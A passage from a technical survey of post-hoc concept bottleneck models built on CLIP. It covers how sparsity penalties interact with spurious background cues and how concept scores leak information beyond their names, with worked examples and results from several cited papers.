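Selection under a budget still favors features that correlate with the class, so a feature that responds to water would be a strong candidate for waterbirds. The penalty on similarity between features might help, since it would make a second water feature less likely to be selected after the first. Equal weights may also help, because a background feature cannot outweigh a bird feature in the same class.

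### Gates and selection per image

Panousis, Ienco and Marcos (2023), in *Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models*, object that a cut-off per class is arbitrary and too rigid, because images of the same class show different things. They give every concept an on-off gate for each image. The class totals become

s_k = Σ_i g_i w_{k,i} z_i,

where g_i is 1 if the gate for concept i is open and 0 if it is closed. A second linear layer reads the image embedding and computes the probability that each gate is open. During training, the gates open at random with these probabilities. A penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far each probability lies from a fixed low value, here 0.0001. A gate that is certain to be open costs about 9.2 by this measure, and the method multiplies the cost by a factor β, also 0.0001. An open gate therefore adds about 0.0009 to the loss for that image and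 stays open only if it lowers the cross-entropy by more.

A model that is sparse by this standard can still use many concepts per image. With the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, the average ImageNet image kept 8.5% of 4,505 concepts, or about 380. On CUB, it kept 21% of 211. Closing the other gates raised accuracy on CUB from 64.7% to 72.3%, which is surprising if the gates only discard irrelevant concepts. A likely reason is that the gate layer takes the entire image embedding as input and is trained on the class labels. It could learn to open the gate for "webbed feet" whenever the image shows water, so that the pattern of open gates carries information about the class. Panousis and colleagues also note that a gate can turn off a concept that CLIP wrongly scores high, but cannot restore one that CLIP fails to detect.

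*Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) uses such gates to tell generated images from photographs and checks how the selection changes with β and the random seed. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) makes the description of the image itself sparse, before any class is considered.

Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) use a simpler gate in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*. They subtract a learned offset from each concept score and set negative results to zero, so a concept counts only if its score exceeds the offset. They combine this with an elastic net on the label layer because sparsity within each class does not ensure that the model as a whole uses few concepts, since one class may ignore a concept that another uses. By their count, Label-free CBM on ImageNet used 4,238 of its 4,521 concepts for an average image, when all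 classes are taken together. Their own model used 21 of 3,000 on ImageNet, but 81 of 200 on CUB.

They also report that the weight penalty made the classifier "over-rely on a single concept". To counter this, they added dropout, which sets a random 20% of the gated scores to zero at each training step, so that the classifier cannot depend on any one of them.

Stammer and colleagues start with an ordinary classifier on the same encoder and add concepts one at a time, always choosing the concept that best explains the part of the classifier's output that the current concepts miss. The final model can predict from the first few concepts alone, and it stops adding concepts for an image once it is confident enough. If a background concept came first, the model might stop right after it on images with a typical background.

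Choosing fewer concepts for each image does not ensure that they are the right ones. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, compared several kinds of gates on CUB, where human labels record which of 312 attributes each photograph shows. With CLIP scores and on-off gates, their model reached 69.7% accuracy with about 14 open gates per image, but its precision, the share of selected attributes that the labels marked as present, was only 20%. With scores from a predictor trained on the attribute labels, accuracy was 69.6% and precision was 53%. The number of open gates was also nearly the same, so neither it nor accuracy would have revealed the difference in precision. However, precision did rise as the selection became stricter.

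### Two concepts, one penalty

A small example shows how L1 treats a spurious concept. Half the training images show waterbirds, labeled +1, and half landbirds, labeled −1. Each image has two concept scores, each either +1 or −1. The background score agrees with the label in 95% of images, the same rate as in Waterbirds, and the score for a part of the bird agrees in 80%. Their correlations with the label are 0.9 and 0.6. If their errors are independent within each class, the two scores have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 with each other.

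With squared loss and an L1 penalty of strength λ, the best weights satisfy two equations as long as both are positive:

w_background + 0.54 w_part = 0.9 − λ

0.54 w_background + w_part = 0.6 − λ

| λ | Background weight | Bird-part weight | Accuracy in training | Accuracy after deleting the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 95% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 95% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 95% | 80% |
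| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0 | 95% | chance |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0 | 95% | chance |

Even without a penalty, the bird part gets a low weight, because most of its information about the label is also in the background. As λ grows, both weights fall by the same amount, so the smaller one reaches zero first, at about λ = 0.25. From there until λ = 0.9, the background is the only concept in the model.

All five models make the same predictions. The background weight always exceeds the bird-part weight, so the background score determines the prediction whenever the two scores disagree. If the background score matches the background exactly, every model misclassifies all landbirds on water and all waterbirds on land, and the penalty does not change this. But choosing the sparsest model with nearly the best validation accuracy would select one that uses only the background score.

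The models differ once someone deletes the background concept. The unpenalized model still has a small weight on the bird part and gets 80% right, while the sparse model has no weights left to predict with. (With more than two classes, a small leftover weight might not be enough to compete with the other classes' totals.) Retraining would solve the problem, because the concept scores still contain the bird-part information that the sparse layer gave no weight. If the researcher removes the background from the concept list and refits the layer with λ = 0.25, the bird part gets a weight of 0.35.

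A squared penalty spreads the weight instead. With ½λw² and λ = 0.25, the background weight falls to 0.63 and the bird-part weight rises from 0.16 to 0.21. For squared loss, dropping 20% of the scores at random has the same effect as this penalty, which fits the reason Schrodi and colleagues give for using dropout. The background still decides the prediction whenever the two concepts disagree, and would do so at any penalty strength. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020) found little benefit from squared penalties. It varied the penalty strength in classifiers of film and book reviews and tested them on texts edited to reverse the label. Choosing the strength carefully improved accuracy by at most about two percentage points, and on the book reviews the strongest penalty gave the worst result. The paper attributes this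 to the many spurious words that correlate too strongly with the class for a penalty to suppress.

### The role of the training data

L1 selects concepts by how well they predict the label in training, whether or not they are spurious. If the background agreed with the label in only 75% of the training images, its correlation would be 0.5, and a strong penalty would keep the bird part and drop the background. If it agreed in half of them, its weight would be zero with or without a penalty.

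Changing the data can therefore reduce a reliance on the background that changing λ cannot. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) refits only the last linear layer of a trained network, using a small set of images in which the background does not predict the class. This matched or outperformed the best methods of the time on benchmarks with spurious correlations. The network's features already contained enough information about the object, but the original last layer had given it too little weight. A label layer on concept scores is also linear, so the same approach should work there if the scores contain enough information about the bird.

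Removing the cue lowers accuracy on ordinary test images. In the example, the best model without the background gets 80% of them right instead of 95%. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves this kind of trade-off for a regression model with a genuine and a spurious feature, where relying on the spurious feature can lower the error on new data from the same source. A researcher who tunes the penalty on such data will therefore tend to keep the cue.

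### When sparsity removes spurious cues

Sparsity can help when spurious cues are numerous and individually weak. Suppose 50 incidental details, such as the light or the color of a branch, replace the single background score, and all scores again err independently within each class. Each detail agrees with the label in 60% of the training images, which gives it a correlation of 0.2, while the bird part stays at 0.6.

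Without a penalty, the bird part gets a weight of 0.26 and each of the 50 details gets a weight of 0.057. The details' weights add up to 2.9, and together the details predict the label better than the bird part does. If the correlations reversed in a new place, so that each detail agreed with the label in only 40% of images, the details would push the total 0.57 in the wrong direction on average, and the bird part could offset only 0.26 of this. With an L1 penalty between about 0.15 and 0.6, all 50 details have a weight of exactly zero and the model relies on the bird part alone.

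The same threshold can do harm when the spurious cue is strong and the genuine ones are weak. If 50 subtle markings on a bird each have a correlation of 0.2 with the label and the background has a correlation of 0.9, a strong L1 penalty removes all the markings and keeps the background. Waterbirds, with its one strong cue, is closer to this case. Post-hoc models on CLIP may often have the same problem, since sea is much easier to detect than the shape of a beak.

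Wong and colleagues found some evidence that a sparsity penalty can remove background features. They showed crowdworkers images that strongly activated the features used by an ImageNet classifier, and asked whether the images shared a pattern and whether it belonged to the object or its surroundings. The workers found a shared pattern in 20% more cases for the sparse layer than for the dense one, and they assigned a smaller share of the patterns to the surroundings. This would happen if the dense layer used many minor background features that the penalty removed. But the comparison covers only patterns that people could recognize, and it does not measure how the classifier behaves when the surroundings change.

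### A shorter list to check

The more dependable benefit of sparsity is that people can see what the layer uses. In another experiment by Wong and colleagues, crowdworkers saw five features used for an unnamed class, along with their weights, and guessed which of three images the model would score highest for it. They were right 63% of the time with a sparse layer and 36% with a dense one, compared with 33% for random guessing.

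In their study of toxic online comments, they fitted sparse layers to a language model that other researchers had already retrained to stop treating mentions of identity groups as toxic. In the sparse layer, identity words made up 43% of the words shown for features that counted against toxicity, so the retraining had apparently reversed the bias. To check, they added "christianity" to toxic comments that the sparse model had classified correctly, and it then labeled 74% of them non-toxic. The original dense model labeled 62% of the same edited comments non-toxic, although the bias was hard to see in its weights. The sparse layer relied on the cue at least as much as the dense one, but it made the cue easy to find.

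The corresponding case for text concepts is PCBM's label layers on COCO-Stuff, which gave "kitchen" a high weight for microwaves. Earlier research had identified the category that most often appears with each of the 20 classes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained a binary classifier for each class and compared its five highest-weighted concepts with that category. The table groups these concepts, for five of the classes, by whether they describe the object itself.

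| Class | Known companion | Top-five concepts that describe the object | Other top-five concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | Dining table | crockery | dining table, table, column, coaster brake |
| Handbag | Person | bag | person, woman, toiletry, platform |
| Clock | Building | timepiece, clock face, the dial | chimney, plank |
| Keyboard | Mouse | none | mouse, and four terms for computers |
| Skateboard | Person | none | person, footwear, instep, outsole, paved surface |

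For seven of the twelve classes listed, the known companion is among the top five concepts. The model uses pavement, a person and shoes to identify a skateboard. The penalty kept these concepts, as the two-concept example predicts for strong cues, but a person can spot them in seconds. "Chimney" for clocks and "toilet" for hair driers point to associations beyond the known companions.

The case is limited evidence about sparsity because Yuksekgonul and colleagues did not compare these lists with those of a dense layer, and they chose classes already known to be biased. They point out that such an analysis can reveal a bias only if the concept list names it, and that a concept's weight need not equal its causal effect. The names can also mislead. "Coaster brake", a bicycle part, presumably ranks high for cups because CLIP's text encoder responds to the word "coaster". A reader would notice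 that oddity, but would not notice if a score for "clock face" depended partly on the building around the clock.

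## Theory of what concept scores carry beyond their names

If a score for "clock face" depends partly on the building around the clock, it contains information that its name does not cover. This is called leakage, and it limits what sparsity can achieve. A label layer with only five concepts per class can still use other information if the scores for those concepts leak.

### Leakage in a single score

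Suppose an encoder represents webbed feet and water as two directions at right angles, and an image has the value 1 along a direction if the thing is in the picture and 0 if it is not. As in the gull example, the text embedding of "webbed feet" points partly toward the background. Let it be 0.8 along the feet direction and 0.6 along the water direction, which gives it a length of 1. The score is then

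z = 0.8 × feet + 0.6 × water.

| Image | Feet | Water | Score for "webbed feet" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck by a lake | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Duck on a lawn | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Sparrow by a lake | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Sparrow on a lawn | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sparrow by the lake has no webbed feet, but its score is three quarters of the score of the duck on the lawn. The four values are all different, so you can tell from this one number both whether the bird has webbed feet and whether there is water in the picture.

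Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives formal definitions based on mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. Let Ĉ_i be the score for concept i, C_i the true presence of that concept and Y the class. Task leakage means that the score reveals more about the class than the concept itself does:

I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y).

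Inter-concept leakage means that the score for concept i contains more information about another concept j than the presence of concept i does, so I(Ĉ_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j).

In the duck example, suppose half the images show waterbirds, half of the waterbirds have visible webbed feet, no landbird does, and the background matches the class in 95% of images whether or not the feet are visible. Identifying the class takes one bit. The true presence of webbed feet provides 0.31 bits and the score for "webbed feet" provides 0.80, so most of what the score reveals about the class comes from the water in the background.

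Espinosa Zarlenga traces the idea to two papers from 2021. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence an output, and found that an accurate concept predictor may rely on more than the features of its concept. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that continuous scores let the label predictor use information about other concepts or the class.

Rounding the scores to "present" or "absent" can help. In the duck example, a cutoff at 0.7 recovers the feet exactly and discards the water. Rounding would fail if the text embedding were 0.6 along feet and 0.8 along water, because the sparrow by the lake would then outscore the duck on the lawn. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) compares classifiers fitted to continuous and to rounded scores. Rounding lowered accuracy by 0.58 percentage points in one setting and 5.11 in a harder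 one. Some of the lost accuracy may have come from legitimate information, since a continuous score can also reflect how clearly a concept is visible.

Another comparison on CUB suggests leakage in CLIP's scores. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that linear classifiers built on the dataset's 312 attributes reached 47.4% accuracy with human yes-or-no labels as input and 52.6% with CLIP's scores for the same attributes. The paper attributes the difference to the human labels being noisier, which is true of this dataset. But the scores would also do better if they contained information about the species beyond what the attributes' names describe, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

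*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that leakage makes a model harder to intervene on as well as harder to interpret. If a person sets the score for "webbed feet" to zero because the feet are absent, the model also loses any information about the water that the score carried. How strongly CLIP's scores leak in photographs has to be measured, but *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports failure rates of 40–50% in a test of whether the scores separate images with a concept from images without it.

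### The rank argument

Leakage in single scores becomes a larger problem when a label layer can combine many of them. Suppose "orange legs" has a text embedding that is 0.96 along the feet direction and 0.28 along the water direction. A label layer that gives "webbed feet" a weight of 2.73 and "orange legs" a weight of −2.27 computes

2.73 × (0.8 feet + 0.6 water) − 2.27 × (0.96 feet + 0.28 water) ≈ water.

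The feet cancel, and the model has a water detector. Someone who reads the weights will see two concepts about a bird's legs.

The general argument takes a few lines of algebra. Stack the N text embeddings as the rows of a matrix T, so that the concept scores of an image with embedding f(x) are z = T f(x). The label layer computes

s = Wz + b = (WT) f(x) + b,

which is a linear classifier on the embedding itself, with weights WT. If the text embeddings span the whole d-dimensional embedding space, T has a left inverse T⁺, with T⁺T equal to the identity. For any linear classifier V on the embedding, the label layer W = VT⁺ then gives WT = V, so the model reproduces V exactly. The names of the concepts no longer restrict what the model can compute. Rescaling each score to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 does not help, because W and b can undo it.

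Spanning the d-dimensional embedding space requires at least d concepts. The ImageNet model in Label-free CBM has 4,505 concepts for an encoder with 2,048 outputs, and LaBo uses 10,000 phrases on CUB by default. PCBM uses only 206 text concepts for CIFAR-10, too few to span CLIP embeddings with 1,024 entries, which is consistent with its loss of accuracy on that dataset. But any other 206 vectors would impose a restriction of the same dimension, so the loss is not evidence that the scores measure the concepts they are named after.

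Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, call this the linearity problem and demonstrate it on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They replaced the concept list with 2,500 random strings such as "hboxpfschan" and, in another test, with words from Wikipedia's article on Roman law. Models with either list still reached more than 85% accuracy, compared with 91.3% for a linear classifier on the same embeddings.

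To fix this, they compute the concept scores with a small non-linear network, so that the two layers no longer collapse into one. An irrelevant concept list then lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points. This shows that the choice of concepts now matters, but not that the score for "webbed feet" depends on the feet in the image, because the network, like the projection in Label-free CBM, only learns to reproduce a vision-language model's scores.

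Tapli and colleagues also propose a check to run before training. For each class, they average the concept scores over its images, turn the 100 highest averages into shares that sum to 1, and compute the entropy, which is low when a few concepts dominate. On ImageNet100, the GPT-3 concepts had an average entropy of 3.74, the Roman law terms 4.55 and the random strings 4.58, close to the maximum of 4.61. On CUB, the human-chosen attributes (4.38) were barely distinguishable from the Roman law terms (4.53). The check can flag irrelevant lists, but it is unlikely to flag spurious concepts, since "ocean" would score well above most other concepts for seabirds.

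### Random concepts

The rank argument applies to any vectors that span the space, including those of meaningless texts. Yan and colleagues tested this on CUB with 512-dimensional CLIP embeddings, building each random concept from one to five words drawn from the whole English vocabulary. With 512 concepts, the random words classified the birds as well as GPT-3's descriptions did. Their accuracy fell slightly with 256 concepts and sharply with 64. Phrases made of random colors and the word "wings" did better than random words when there were few concepts, but worse when there were many, because similar phrases have similar embeddings and cover few directions.

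The paper's explanation is that the embeddings of random texts are nearly orthogonal, so 512 of them preserve all the information in the image embedding, although linear independence would be enough for this.

Srivastava and colleagues proved how the error falls as random concepts are added. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The concept layer is linear, and its k × d weights are independent draws from a standard normal distribution.
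- The label layer is linear and can use all k scores.
- The embedding varies in every direction, so that its covariance matrix is positive definite, with largest eigenvalue λ_max.

Take any linear classifier with weights w on the embedding, and let the label layer approximate its output as well as it can. The expected squared error is at most

λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² for k < d, and 0 for k ≥ d.

The label layer can reach only weight vectors in the span of the k random directions, so its error depends on the part of w outside that span. Because the directions are random, the proof can use symmetry to show that, after a suitable rotation, each of the d coordinates of w contains on average 1/d of the squared length. The label layer can match k of these coordinates, which leaves an average fraction 1 − k/d of the squared length unmatched. λ_max converts this mismatch in weights into a bound on the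 output error.

With d = 512, the bound falls by an eighth with 64 random concepts and by half with 256. Yan and colleagues lost little accuracy at 256, which is compatible with the bound because a class total can be somewhat wrong and still be the highest. The bound is also loose if the embeddings vary mostly in a few directions.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that far fewer than d random concepts may be enough to preserve the information in a network's d-dimensional activations. They use the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which states that a random projection to fewer dimensions nearly preserves all pairwise distances in a finite set of points, if enough dimensions remain. Another version of the lemma covers smooth curved surfaces. If the activations lie on such a surface of dimension m, the number of random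 projections needed grows in proportion to m but only with the logarithm of d. An image embedding of 512 numbers may vary in far fewer than 512 independent ways, in which case a modest number of meaningless scores preserves the arrangement of the images, and a sufficiently flexible label predictor could recover the original activations from those scores.

For a flat surface, they construct the label predictor explicitly. They assume that every activation vector can be written as a = Uz, where U has m orthonormal columns, that the original classifier is linear before its softmax, and that the concept scores are c = σ(Pa), where P is a random K × d matrix with K ≥ m and σ is an invertible function. Inverting σ gives PUz. With probability 1, the K × m matrix PU has linearly independent columns, so its pseudoinverse recovers z exactly. Multiplying z by U restores a, which can then be passed to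 the original classifier. Post-hoc models usually have no σ, so these steps combine into a single dense linear label layer.

Real activations do not lie exactly on a flat surface, and the authors stress that in some settings they may not lie on a low-dimensional curved one either. Their experiments still fit the argument. On CIFAR-100, with a frozen CLIP encoder, they used random unit vectors as concepts and trained only the label layer, with an elastic net. As the number of random concepts grew, accuracy rose toward that of a classifier without a bottleneck, and a linear decoder reconstructed the activations more accurately. Models with concepts from GPT-3, ConceptNet or Broden, a collection of labeled concept images, were only marginally more accurate than models with the same number of random concepts. Results were similar on CIFAR-10, CUB and a synthetic dataset.

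High accuracy is therefore very weak evidence that a post-hoc model's concepts match their names. A real model's concepts may still be meaningful, since good and random concepts can reach the same accuracy.

### What a limit on the weights rules out

These arguments allow the label layer to use every score. If it has only k non-zero weights for a class, its weight vector on the embedding is

v = w₁t₁ + … + w_k t_k,

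where t₁ to t_k are the text embeddings of the selected concepts. This vector must lie in their span, which has at most k dimensions. By the symmetry in the theorem's proof, the span of five random directions contains on average about 1% of the squared length of a given vector in 512 dimensions.

Training a sparse layer uses the labels to select concepts rather than drawing them at random, and a list of 4,505 concepts contains about 15 quadrillion sets of five. The theorem of Srivastava and colleagues does not cover this selection, so it does not determine how much leakage remains at a given sparsity. In their experiments, accuracy with random concepts did fall as the number of weights per class decreased.

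An L1 penalty also discourages cancellation. The water detector made from "webbed feet" and "orange legs" has absolute weights that sum to 5, whereas a concept whose text embedding pointed straight at water would need a weight of only 1. The penalty therefore makes it harder for a sparse layer to form a hidden background detector from concepts about the bird.

The L1 penalty cannot remove leakage inside a single score. With k = 1 and "webbed feet" as the only concept, v still has 0.6 of its length along water. Training with the penalty may select such a concept over a cleaner one, because the water component makes its score a better predictor of the class in the training data.

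The way concept labels are made can also keep sparsity from preventing leakage. VLG-CBM trains its concept scores on labels from Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects named in a text. It checks for a concept only in images of the classes for which a language model listed that concept. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* points out that a concept marked "present" only in images of one class is almost a label for that class. With random words as concepts, VLG-CBM came close to the accuracy of an ordinary network on CUB, even though one or two concepts accounted for 95% of a typical prediction. When every concept was checked on every image, accuracy dropped for both random and real concepts. The paper concludes that limiting the number of contributing concepts reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it, since models trained on random words still did much better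 than chance.

### Errors in machine-made concept labels

Because we can learn so little from accuracy, Schmalwasser and colleagues examine the concept scores directly. A concept projection is the layer that turns activations into these scores, and they call it faithful if it minimizes the expected error against the true concept labels on the task's images.

This standard is weaker than requiring a score to follow the named concept. Suppose feet are often hidden in grass or too small to see, and most birds with webbed feet are on water. The best guess about the feet will then also use the water, and a projection that does the same can count as faithful under this definition, even though it would fail when the backgrounds change.

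The paper identifies two sources of unfaithfulness. One affects projections learned from a separate set of concept images, as in the original PCBM, because a concept such as "striped" may look different in a collection of fabrics than in the task images. The authors use a bound from domain adaptation theory, which states that the error on the task is at most the error on the concept images, plus a term for how different the two sets are, plus terms that they treat as constant or negligible. To estimate the difference, they train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If its error rate is ε, the estimate is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the sets are indistinguishable and 2 when they are perfectly separable. The estimate needs no concept labels for the task, and its correlation with the actual loss of concept accuracy was above 0.9 on synthetic images and above 0.85 between CUB and Broden.

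The other source affects methods such as Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM, which train on concept labels from a vision-language model. Here the kind of error matters more than the number of errors. The mechanism is easiest to see for a linear projection fitted by least squares. Let δ(x) be the machine's label minus the true label for image x. The fitted weights are

θ̃ = θ* + Σ⁻¹ E[δ(x) f(x)],

where θ* are the weights that the true labels would give and Σ = E[f(x) f(x)ᵀ]. The errors move the weights only through their average product with the activations. Schmalwasser and colleagues derive the same condition for a broad family of models that includes logistic regression.

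One of their examples is a labeler that reports a boat whenever it detects water. Suppose half the images show water, boats are rare enough to ignore, and the labeler wrongly reports a boat in 40% of the water images and in no others. If the encoder has a separate water feature that is +1 when water is present and −1 when it is absent, the average product of that feature and the error is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The "boat" score therefore gets a weight of 0.2 on water, and more training images would not remove that weight.

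Random errors tend to average out. If the labeler flips 25% of all labels at random, the errors are still correlated with the activations, because mislabeling a boat lowers its label and mislabeling a non-boat raises it. But with least squares, this only halves the weights, so their direction and the ranking of images by score stay the same.

### Near-perfect accuracy from wrong concepts

Testing this requires images whose true concepts are known. The experiment uses Elements, a synthetic dataset of geometric objects on white backgrounds, each with a shape, a color and a texture, such as a red striped square. The task is to identify the single object in an image, and chance accuracy is 1 in 36. The experiment compares the trained label layer with an oracle classifier, which applies the correct rule for determining the class from shape, color and texture. The oracle succeeds only if the concept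 scores correctly indicate the concepts they are named for.

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Trained label layer | True rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, several objects that all share the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| True labels, at least one object with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| True labels, visually different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
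| True labels, 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained label layer is nearly perfect in every row because it learns whatever relation holds between scores and classes, even if the score for "striped" responds to something other than stripes. The true rule's accuracy, by contrast, barely changes with random errors in a quarter of the labels, but falls to 54% with CLIP's errors and to 4%, just above chance, with Grounding DINO's.

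Concept accuracy is a poor guide here because each image has only one shape, one color and one texture. Most concepts are therefore absent, and a predictor that nearly always answers "absent" is mostly right but useless. This probably explains how Grounding DINO can have both the 85% and the 4%. The paper's cosine similarity between the learned concept directions and those learned from true labels is also misleading, since it was only 0.02 for the model with random errors, which got 98% of the concepts right.

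Schmalwasser and colleagues propose detecting systematic errors by measuring the correlation between the labeler's errors and the encoder's activations. The average correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so they prefer Grounding DINO by this criterion. The true rule gives the reverse order. The three correlations are close together, and the measure leaves out the size of the errors, which must also be considered according to the paper's theory. Computing the correlation also requires true concept labels, which could be used to check the scores directly.

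Because the true concepts in the synthetic shapes are known, the table shows that a trained label layer can completely hide wrong concept scores. It can't show how wrong the scores are in photographs. The authors attribute Grounding DINO's failure partly to the gap between the natural images it was trained on and shapes on a white background. On CUB's photographs, Srivastava and colleagues found that Grounding DINO detected 97% of the attributes that were present, and that 72% of its detections were correct. Elements also has no scenery, so misleading backgrounds can't have caused any of the errors in the table.

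In their appendix, Schmalwasser and colleagues repeat one part of the analysis on photographs. For the first 50 attributes of CUB, the errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO all correlated significantly with the encoder's activations, while random flips of 40% of the labels showed no such pattern. This supports the claim that machine-made labels have systematic errors in photographs too. But the analysis treats the noisy human labels as the truth, so some of the errors may be the annotators' mistakes. It also does not test the true rule or whether the errors follow the background.

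### Whether leakage can be harmless

Leakage and unfaithfulness can occur separately. On Elements, the model trained on true labels from the task made no concept errors, yet its trained label layer had the highest leakage of the four models with correctly labeled concept images, at 0.56 on an established measure. The model trained on visually different images had the least faithful concept directions and the lowest leakage, at 0.41. The oracle classifier has zero leakage by definition, however wrong the scores are. Making the concept scores accurate on average would therefore not stop a label layer from using other information in them.

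Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is worth having. Most concept lists leave out something needed to tell the classes apart, as a list without "scales" does for reptiles. A model whose scores contained only information about their named concepts would then be inaccurate. In the paper's experiments on CUB, performance dropped more when concepts were missing for bottlenecks that restrict leakage, such as those whose label predictor is trained on true concept labels. The paper calls leakage benign if it improves accuracy while corrections by a person still work, and finds that training can achieve this if it also minimizes the class error with all concepts set to their true values. Post-hoc models with text concepts usually can't be trained this way because they have no true concept values.

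The defense also does not cover misleading backgrounds. Espinosa Zarlenga calls it a legitimate concern that leakage may help a label predictor learn spurious correlations, but sets it aside as a problem of neural networks in general.

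## Probes of what concept scores respond to

Without using the label layer, researchers can test whether concept scores contain background information. They can train a second classifier to recognize the background from the scores. They can also cover a part of the object, or pick images that lack that part, and check whether its score falls.

### Reading the background from bird concepts

Kim and colleagues ran the first kind of test on Waterbirds. They scored the images against the 112 CUB attributes, which describe only the bird. They then trained a classifier to predict from these scores whether the background was land or water, a task on which guessing would give 50% accuracy.

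| Input to the background classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 network | 90.1% |
| PCBM scores from CLIP | 72.8% |
| Concept predictions of a bottleneck trained on human labels | 53.0% |

The PCBM scores contain a good deal of information about the background, although none of the concepts refers to it. Kim and colleagues offer two explanations. CLIP may have learned to associate the features of waterbirds with the sea and those of landbirds with forests. Alternatively, background information may leak through because PCBM's scores are real numbers, whereas the human-labeled bottleneck marks each concept as present or absent. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the two models differ in both respects. Repeating the test with CLIP's scores rounded to yes or no would help.

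The number of concepts may also matter, because even scores for meaningless texts preserve part of the information in the image embedding. A natural control would be to use 112 random words as the concepts.

A probe like this shows that the scores contain background information, but not that the label layer uses it, because the probe is trained on background labels and the label layer on class labels. On Waterbirds the background strongly predicts the class in the training data, and PCBM's low worst-group accuracy in the same paper suggests that the label layer does use it. But the probe uses all 112 scores, while a label layer with five non-zero weights per class combines far fewer, so we can't infer from the 72.8% how much background information would reach a sparse model's prediction.

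The concept predictions could contain background information even though the probe's accuracy was only 53.0%. If the probe was trained on the skewed training images, it could have learned to recognize the type of bird instead of the background. It would then be right about half the time on balanced test images.

Yes-or-no labels can also have this bias. To replace the human labels, Kim and colleagues asked LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, whether each concept was present. LLaVA often judged can openers and letter openers to be wooden when they were photographed on a wooden table. When the researchers removed the background for this question, the share of letter openers judged wooden fell from 41% to 11%, and the share of can openers fell from 21% to 3%.

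### CLIP on unfamiliar backgrounds

The first explanation assumes that CLIP associates objects with their usual surroundings. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) tested this in *Concept Regions Matter* with a dataset called COVAR. They took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object on 20 backgrounds, such as a beach, a railway track or a kitchen. The ViT-B/16 version of CLIP was on average 23.8 percentage points less accurate on the resulting 33,000 images than on the original photographs. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others.

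Agarwal and colleagues looked for the cause of each error, since the editing may also have altered the object and an accuracy drop alone doesn't show that CLIP relied on the background. They grouped each image's patches into clusters with similar embeddings, then blocked the encoder's attention to one cluster at a time and measured how far the image's similarity to the predicted class name fell. If the clusters whose blocking caused the largest drops lay mainly in the background, they classed the error as background-driven. For the other errors, they used GPT-4o to judge whether CLIP had confused two similar-looking classes, such as a chimpanzee and a siamang.

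The table gives the shares of errors for ViT-B/16. CounterAnimals is an earlier benchmark of animal photographs with common and uncommon backgrounds.

| Images | Background-driven errors | Confusion of similar classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 9.1% | 46.6% |
| CounterAnimals | 6.7% | 60.4% |
| COVAR, new backgrounds | 15.6% | 43.7% |
| COVAR, new backgrounds and changed object size | 33.9% | 23.7% |

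New backgrounds cause some of CLIP's errors, but most have other causes. For this reason, the paper also objects to CounterAnimals, which uses lower accuracy on uncommon backgrounds to measure reliance on the background. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of that benchmark's easy images and 46.6% of its hard ones, but the background-driven share was nearly the same, at 6.2% and 7.3%.

The background matters much more when the object is small. When the object's size changed as well, accuracy on COVAR fell from 52.2% to 25.0%, and background-driven errors rose from about 7% of all images to about 25%. Agarwal and colleagues tested 18 CLIP-style encoders. On new backgrounds with the object at its original size, 17 of them confused similar classes more often than they made background-driven errors. When the size also changed, background-driven errors were more common for 14 of the 18. Larger models did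 not reliably have a smaller share of these errors, but dividing the image into smaller patches seemed to help. With the same training data, the share was 50.7% for an encoder with 32 × 32 pixel patches and 30.5% for one with 16 × 16 pixel patches.

COVAR uses the names of whole objects, so it is only indirect evidence about scores for parts. Webbed feet take up little of a photograph, so the results for small objects are probably the better guide to their scores. The analysis also counts only errors, which leaves out cases like the paper's example of a water ouzel, a bird that CLIP identified correctly because of the water around it.

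### Parts that are present and parts that are absent

*Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* tests whether CLIP's score for a concept that names a part depends on the part being visible or on the class of the image. For each concept, it compares the average score on three sets of images: a class that normally has the part, with the part visible; the same class with the part missing from the picture; and a second class that does not normally have the part. If the score depends on the part being visible, only the first set should score high. If it depends on the class, the first two sets should score about the same.

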